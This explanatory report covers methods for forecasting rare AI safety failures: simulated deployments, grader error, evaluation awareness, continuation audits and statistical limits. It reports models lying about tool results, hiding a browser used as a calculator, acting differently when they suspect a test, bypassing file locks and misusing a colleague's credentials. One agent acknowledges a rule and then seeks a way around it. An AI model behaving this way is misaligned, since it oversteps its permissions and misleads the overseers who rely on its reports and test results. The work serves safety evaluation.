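The elicitation rate also changes with Bloom's settings. One model was deliberately altered to grow more cheerful during a conversation. With most models running the conversations, it scored about six points higher than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 the gap was about one point. In a test of whether models favour their own work when judging, adding a single example transcript raised the rates, while longer conversations tended to lower them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased of four models under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three shifted considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Some comparisons between models therefore hold across settings, even though the changes in the rates make the rates themselves hard to interpret.

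### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model on real conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply.

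An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, write instructions for an AI to grade each item, and then freeze the graders. The share of replies a grader flags becomes the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders score real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

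Evaluators do not have to guess which situations matter, because situations appear in the sample about as often as they did in recent use. The new model can also fail in conversations where the old one behaved well, so the sample does not have to contain examples of the failure.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only people who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover those uses. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, sexual content, and lying about the results of a web search or another tool.

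The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the main test. Williams and colleagues registered them publicly before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were more than ten times larger.

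Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The sample was small, with only 13 cases where both methods were available and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

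The researchers had also expected the simulation to beat the simplest forecast, that each failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. However, a developer can't take full advantage of this, because nobody knows before the release which categories will change.

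The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
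| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows why the method is useful. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The automated audit found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so it would have revealed the problem before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour.

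The forecast rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2, but the real rate more than tripled. A developer who relied on the forecast might have moved on to other problems while this one was getting worse.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Neither the model nor the users' messages had changed, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without its effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, which OpenAI has since fixed.

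Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites. Reconstructing all the files and websites is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers give that model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to online services. They tested this on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. Without these aids, a model asked to tell the real ending of a session from the simulated one picked wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it picked wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

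OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehaviour.

Outside researchers don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. OpenAI notes that how people use AI has changed significantly since 2023 and 2024, so old conversations may not reveal the same failures as recent ones.

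### The floor for counting

OpenAI says it can't expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing a failure that occurs at exactly that rate, and one or two sightings would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

Discovering a new behaviour requires more examples than counting a known one. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed the audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. After allowing for chance and for up to ten such behaviours, they could rule out only those that occurred more than about once in 35,000 conversations. The audit found none, but it could easily have missed a behaviour half as common.

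A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated conversations, so developers have to use targeted attacks or estimate its rate indirectly.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

A larger sample helps only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, and a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. In a million transcripts, the judge would flag about nine of the ten or so real failures, along with about 1,000 harmless transcripts. Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, and a tester who counted every flag as a failure would report a rate about 100 times too high.

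If p is the true rate, d the share of real failures that the judge detects, and f its false-alarm rate, then

measured rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

When p is much smaller than f, nearly all of the measured rate comes from false alarms. A tester can subtract them, but only if they know f extremely precisely. If they estimated f at 0.1% and it was actually 0.11%, they would leave 100 false alarms in the count, more than ten times the number of correct flags.

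Checking the flagged transcripts is more practical. People can read about 1,000 transcripts but not a million, and careful reviewers would find the nine real failures. Dividing nine by the judge's 90% detection rate gives an estimate of ten. But the reviewers can't learn that rate from the flagged transcripts, because the missed failure is among the other 999,000. They would have to test the judge on known failures, which may be easier to spot than new ones.

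A second AI judge could do the first round of checking. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep about eight of the nine real failures and only one of the 1,000 false alarms. But the two judges would likely make mistakes on some of the same transcripts, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Using the same judge throughout does not solve the problem either. If the true rate tripled from 1 to 3 per 100,000, the judge's measured rate would rise only from 100.9 to 102.7 per 100,000. A forecast that used the same judge could then seem almost perfect while missing the tripling.

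OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than this imaginary judge. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 in 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-alarm rate on those replies can't be much higher than that. But if that rate were 3 in 100,000, most of the flags would still be wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as the outputs of validated but possibly imperfect graders.

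The share of failures that a grader catches can also change over time. OpenAI's graders decide whether a model lied by reading its written reasoning as well as its answer. If a future model left out the reasoning that revealed its lies, the measured rate of lying would fall even if the model lied just as often.

Some apparent mistakes by a judge are disagreements about the definition. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used one judge to detect coding agents that edited files when the user had only asked questions. A person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three. In all three cases, the agent had changed only comments or documents, which the checker considered unimportant but which counted under the rubric. By the checker's standard, only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts would have been correct, and the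 reported rates would have fallen by almost half. Lim and Neo kept the strict definition. Either definition is reasonable, but anyone comparing two published rates needs to know which one each study used.

### Tests that models recognise

A failure rate measured accurately in tests can still be wrong for real use if the model recognises the tests and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for reasoning about graders or oversight that lay outside the task itself, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

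| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times of real use | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times of real use | 0.84–76% |

The copy usually recognised the traditional tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

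A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so these figures don't show how inaccurate a measured rate is. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) examined the effect of this recognition directly by editing models' reasoning. Adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" changed how often the models took covert actions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a simpler experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, but it suggests that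 a result about evaluation awareness may not hold for the next model.

Anthropic's own figures for the closely related Mythos 5.2 are harder to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured failure rates.

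*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six OpenAI models studied did worse on the safety tests than when they faced comparable decisions in real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them. A test of this kind would overstate how dangerous the models are.

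Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what it measured moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. One plausible explanation is that an agent that thinks a test measures persistence will push past a warning it would have obeyed in ordinary work.

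Other evidence suggests that training can make a model sensitive to its beliefs about what a grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool.

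The researchers did this with early and late versions of a model from an o3 training run that included no safety training. The two copies of the early version behaved fairly similarly, but the honesty of the late version depended heavily on what it had learned about graders. The released o3 did have safety training, so it might react less strongly. Still, if a model's honesty depends on what it has learned about graders, a low rate of dishonesty on a test may show only that the model guessed correctly that the grader wanted honesty.

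These findings rule out a single correction for evaluation awareness. The one-sentence warning reduced Fable 5.2's failure rate to about a fifth, while OpenAI's models failed more often in tests than in real use. A developer who wants to correct a rate would have to measure the gap between testing and real use for each model and kind of test, as OpenAI has started to do.

### Making tests harder to recognise

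Testers can instead make the test resemble real use. In the second version of Petri, Anthropic distinguished clues in the surroundings that a scenario is a test, such as implausible user behavior or inconsistent tool outputs, from clues in the task itself. Testers can usually remove the first kind. The second is harder to avoid because, for example, a test of whether a model abuses sensitive information has to give it sensitive information, and that alone may be enough for the model to identify the scenario as a possible test.

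Anthropic tested its two remedies, the rewritten scenarios and the program that rejects implausible messages, on ten models. For Claude models, the new scenarios reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7% and the program by 37.2%. Together they reduced it by 47.3%. Anthropic counted only cases in which a model said it suspected a test. Anthropic expects that unspoken suspicion also fell, but has no firm evidence of how much.

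Continuation audits, which Lim and Neo introduced in November 2026, combine Petri with the idea of replaying real sessions. Each audit takes a real session from the SWE-chat collection and cuts it partway through. An auditor model then writes the next few messages and tool responses, steering the session towards a chosen temptation, but the files, the project and the user's tone all come from real work. The judge scores only what happens after the cut. Outsiders can use the method because it needs no private data.

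Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, using 100 sessions, three scenarios and three recent models. To measure realism, they had an AI judge compare transcripts with a separate set of real sessions and pick the more realistic one in each pair. The judge picked the audits 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time, so it found them about equally realistic. When Petri built the same scenarios from scratch, the judge picked its transcripts 29% of the time. This check used only ten of the original sessions. Across all 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was in a test, and five transcripts showed some suspicion, which is no higher than the rate of one in 100 in the unaltered sessions.

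Even a realistic test does not necessarily measure how often a failure occurs in actual use. In the audits, failure rates varied far more by scenario than by model. Across models, 1% to 6% of audits ended with the agent using a colleague's login details, and 6% to 31% ended with it acting on what was only a question. When the agent needed to edit a locked file, it tried to get around the lock in 87% to 94% of cases.

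That last figure may look worse than it is, because an agent might reasonably have taken the lock for a fault that needed fixing. So Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the lock. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

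The low figure for login details, by contrast, understates how often agents misuse the details they find. In some of those audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's details, so it had no chance to misuse them. Suppose the agent found the details in only 20 of 100 sessions and used them in five. The failure rate would be 5% per session but 25% per opportunity. The 25% figure would be the better guide for a company that keeps passwords where its agents are sure to find them.

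## What a test with no failures says about wide use

Many tests for severe failures find none. If a tester sees no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate may still be above zero, but the tester can calculate how high it could be before that result would be surprising.

### The rule of three

The probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n, as before, where p is the failure rate. Testers usually set their upper limit at the rate for which this probability is 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives

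n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

At any higher rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. They give it for samples of more than 30. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

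Three thousand trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. In a service with 10 million uses a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and even then the service could fail up to ten times a day.

The true rate may be far below the upper limit. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that did not appear in clinical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Upper limits can mislead for the same reason when comparing models. A model with no failures in 3,000 trials has an upper limit of 0.1%, compared with about 0.06% for one with two failures in 10,000, but the first looks worse only because its test was smaller.

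*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several limits together makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose harm occurs only if a model writes a dangerous command and a filter misses it, and each has passed 3,000 trials without a failure. Each 95% limit is about 1 in 1,000, so multiplying them gives about 1 in a million. If the two failures are independent and every failure rate was equally likely before testing, the 95% limit for both happening together is less than half that.

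### What breaks the limit

A set of 3,000 prompts may contain far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Suppose a team writes 100 prompts and has a program reword each one 30 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt, the team has effectively run 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Usually the responses differ somewhat between versions, so the right figure lies in between.

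Missed failures also raise the limit. If a judge catches a share d of real failures, each trial records a failure with probability p × d, so the limit becomes 3/(n × d). A judge that misses 40% of failures raises it from 0.1% to about 0.17%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they included and for how long. Duration also matters for chatbots because some failures develop only in long conversations.

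The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose medical questions make up 0.1% of that mix, but 1% of real use after a hospital adopts the model. The test probably contained about three medical questions, and three answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% on such questions. Medical questions alone could then cause failures on 0.6% of all real prompts, six times the supposed limit. The limit is even less informative about attackers, because they search for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing prompts at random.

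The count of trials without a failure restarts after each repair. If testers find a failure, retrain the model and then run 1,000 trials without a failure, only those 1,000 tested the new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system.

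### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about computers in aircraft, trains and power stations. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

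They asked what a period of perfect operation tells us about the future. Suppose that before the test we consider every failure rate equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so software that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take more than 100,000 years with a single copy of the software. The formula also works for prompts. After 3,000 failure-free trials, the chance that the next 10 million uses are all failure-free is 0.03%.

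Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military command system, increasing the average time between failures less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, required nearly 12 times as much total testing, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

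*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, if one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

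Measuring the death rate is harder still. To estimate it to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Common harms are much easier to test for. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

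In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list objected to the small fleet. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take only 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on the road is more like a release than a test, and the people around them would bear the risk.

AI developers can run far more trials than a car company can, because a bad answer in a test need not hurt anyone. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates that generating and judging 11,250 short answers would cost about a dollar, so 3 million would cost roughly $250, although long tasks with a leading model would cost far more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already noticed that cheap computing made very long simulated tests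 possible in their field, which gave engineers more reason to doubt whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was right. A developer with 3 million clean answers faces the same two doubts, because it is much harder to get 3 million independent, realistic prompts and a judge that reliably detects failures than to get the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. People sometimes cite them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but they say they never proposed one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

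Engineers can design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power barred engineers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. AI developers could similarly require a separate check before a model takes an irreversible action.

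### What earlier evidence adds

Testers usually have some evidence before a test begins, such as how an earlier version performed or how well a training method has worked before. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with the test result.

This helps most when the test could have exposed the suspected problem. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 90% chance of being sound, with one failure in 10 million uses, and a 10% chance of having been badly trained. If a badly trained model would fail once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean trials reduce the chance that the model is bad to about 0.5%. If it would fail once in 100,000 uses, the same trials reduce that chance only to 9.7%. Nearly all the developer's confidence then comes from the original 90% estimate, so someone should check where that estimate came from.

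Littlewood and Strigini give an extreme example. An engineer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one version of the calculation, a thousand hours without a failure raises the engineer's confidence by four percentage points, so it must already have been 46% before the test.

A good record provides limited support for a method's reliability. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we began with no idea how reliable it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, a developer would put the chance that the next one is safe at 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate is too high for AI because the formula treats releases as similar, independent trials, while each new model is usually more capable than the last.

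In experiments, combining programs written by separate teams improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. They tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two AI safeguards could share a weakness for the same reason, so a developer should measure how often they fail together.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that ignoring prior evidence and using the upper limit in every calculation to be safe can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A planner who put the upper limit into the expected-harm formula would rank harms partly by how little anyone had tested them. There is also no neutral way to represent ignorance. If we assume that all failure rates are equally likely, the chance of 10 million clean uses after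 3,000 clean trials is 0.03%. Under another standard assumption, it is 1.7%. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of more than 50, so the estimate depends mostly on which one we choose.

### Asking the same question many times

So far each trial has counted only as a pass or a fail. A tester can learn more from a test with no failures by sampling many answers to each prompt, since a model that passed on a prompt once may still fail on it occasionally.

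Broadwater adapts an idea from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration to reveal weaknesses sooner. The study used 90 prompts covering 18 kinds of risk. Four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then up to 100 times at several sampling temperatures.

Two small models looked almost equally safe on the ordinary test, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. But with 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma failed 19.5%.

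Repetition alone can't explain this contrast, because three answers per prompt and 100 answers per prompt estimate the same average. On the benchmark's scale, Gemma's results over 100 answers correspond to a score of about 0.88. The gap between 0.88 and 0.978 is unlikely to be due to chance, so part of it probably comes from something else, such as a difference in scoring.

The comparison also depends on the definition of failure, with Gemma failing between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's were answers that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request but weren't labelled harmful. Counting only harmful answers, GPT-OSS failed 1.3% of the time and Gemma 5.4%. A smaller OpenAI model judged the answers, and Broadwater checked only 100 of its verdicts by hand.

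Repeating prompts helps identify the unreliable ones. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10% gives three clean answers 73% of the time, but 100 clean answers less than once in 30,000 attempts. By the rule of three, 100 clean answers put the upper limit on that prompt's elicitation probability at about 3%. They reveal little about other prompts, and 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are not 9,000 independent trials. Testers should use their budget to try more prompts if they are worried that an unusual prompt will cause a failure, and to repeat the prompts they have if they are worried about an unusual answer. Broadwater found that the estimated rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

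The comparison with electronics works less well for temperature. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, even though higher temperatures make answers more random. The other three models' rates changed little. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that software has no clear equivalent of physical stress. A tester therefore can't assume a model that passes at a high temperature will be safer at a low one.

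### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Testers can also use repeated sampling to forecast failures that a test was too small to find. Suppose no prompt in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 2%, but a few come close. In a deployment with 100,000 similar prompts, some will probably be riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues developed a method at Anthropic to predict how much riskier.

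They first measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test, and then convert it into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

As the probability p rises from 0 towards 1, the score rises from minus infinity towards plus infinity, so forecasters can extend a straight line through the scores without predicting a probability above 1.

Next they look at how quickly prompts become scarcer as the score rises. Let S(x) be the share of prompts that score above x. Among the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume that

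log S(x) = ax + b

where a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three patterns. In the pattern known as the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

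where μ sets the position of the distribution and β its spread. When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. Theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores follow this pattern and not one of the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest a reason by analogy with the way language models improve during training, but the main support is that the line often fits.

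They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared distances from the line. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these ten scores describe roughly the riskiest 1% of prompts. The other scores don't affect the line.

To forecast a deployment of n prompts, they find the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

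Since log(1/n) equals −log n, rearranging gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has the sign of b reversed, apparently by mistake. To convert Q back to the forecast probability, use p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose that, in a test, the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.01. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58, and we can use it to predict the rest of the table.

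| Riskiest share of prompts | n | Starting score | Starting elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in n raises the score by about 0.41. The probability rises tenfold at first, but only about threefold in the last step. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect the riskiest one to produce the harmful answer about one time in eight.

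Jones and colleagues call this highest probability the worst-query risk. They also forecast the fraction of prompts whose probability exceeds a given threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 47 million would produce the harmful answer at least half the time.

The third forecast is the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer if the model answers each prompt once. This can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce one. Among the 100,000 prompts in the example, about 900 have a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 of producing a harmful answer, 90 have a probability between 0.01 and 0.046, and ten have a higher one. Together they should produce at least two harmful answers on average, so the chance of getting at least one is about 90% or higher.

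### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a model without safeguards wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers divided the prompts into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment, then checked the forecasts against the larger sets. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

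Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Many of these errors are less alarming because they concerned tiny probabilities. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million is a thousandfold error, but a prompt with either probability of failing would be unlikely to fail in a deployment of this size.

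The comparison method was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The difference suggests that ordinary prompts predict the worst ones poorly.

In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one sentence or keyword directly from the model. This takes little compute, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would elicit a harmful answer with a probability above one half. With sampling, the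 score is undefined for a prompt that never fails, so when fewer than ten prompts produced any harmful answers, the researchers had to draw 500 answers per prompt.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

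Because the line depends on only ten scores, chance differences in the test can change the forecast considerably. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 13% when the riskiest 0.1% of prompts start at 0.01, but it would be 4% if they started at 0.005 and 29% if they started at 0.02. Jones and colleagues recommend adding estimates of uncertainty. They also suggest updating the forecast after release, when the developer can see more prompts and check whether the line still fits.

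The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test, because larger ones could not be checked. A real service may answer billions of prompts, and nobody has verified that the linear trend holds at that scale. The method also requires test prompts that come from the same mix as real ones, but attackers who adapt to the model's answers will not follow that mix.

### A rare kind of prompt missing from the test

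The most serious problem arises even if the test and the deployment draw prompts from the same mix. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, such as a request in a language that the safety training neglected. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary prompts. The line through those scores may fit perfectly and still predict a worst case of 13% when prompts in the neglected language produce the harmful answer 90% of the time.

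Schwarzer and Niekum found that such underestimates are common with real prompts. They used user messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection to forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example with a small model, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They show mathematically that a missing kind of prompt pushes the forecast down, while a curved tail can push it either way. A larger test is less likely to miss a rare kind of prompt, but no calculation can recover information that the test prompts don't contain.

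Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the worst scores in the simulated deployment, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model could become more predictable by becoming worse. In one early run, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To discourage this, the main version of the method leaves out any adjustment to a prompt's score that would make the model riskier on that prompt.

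In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. On passwords not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error was about eight times smaller. Training the model just to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

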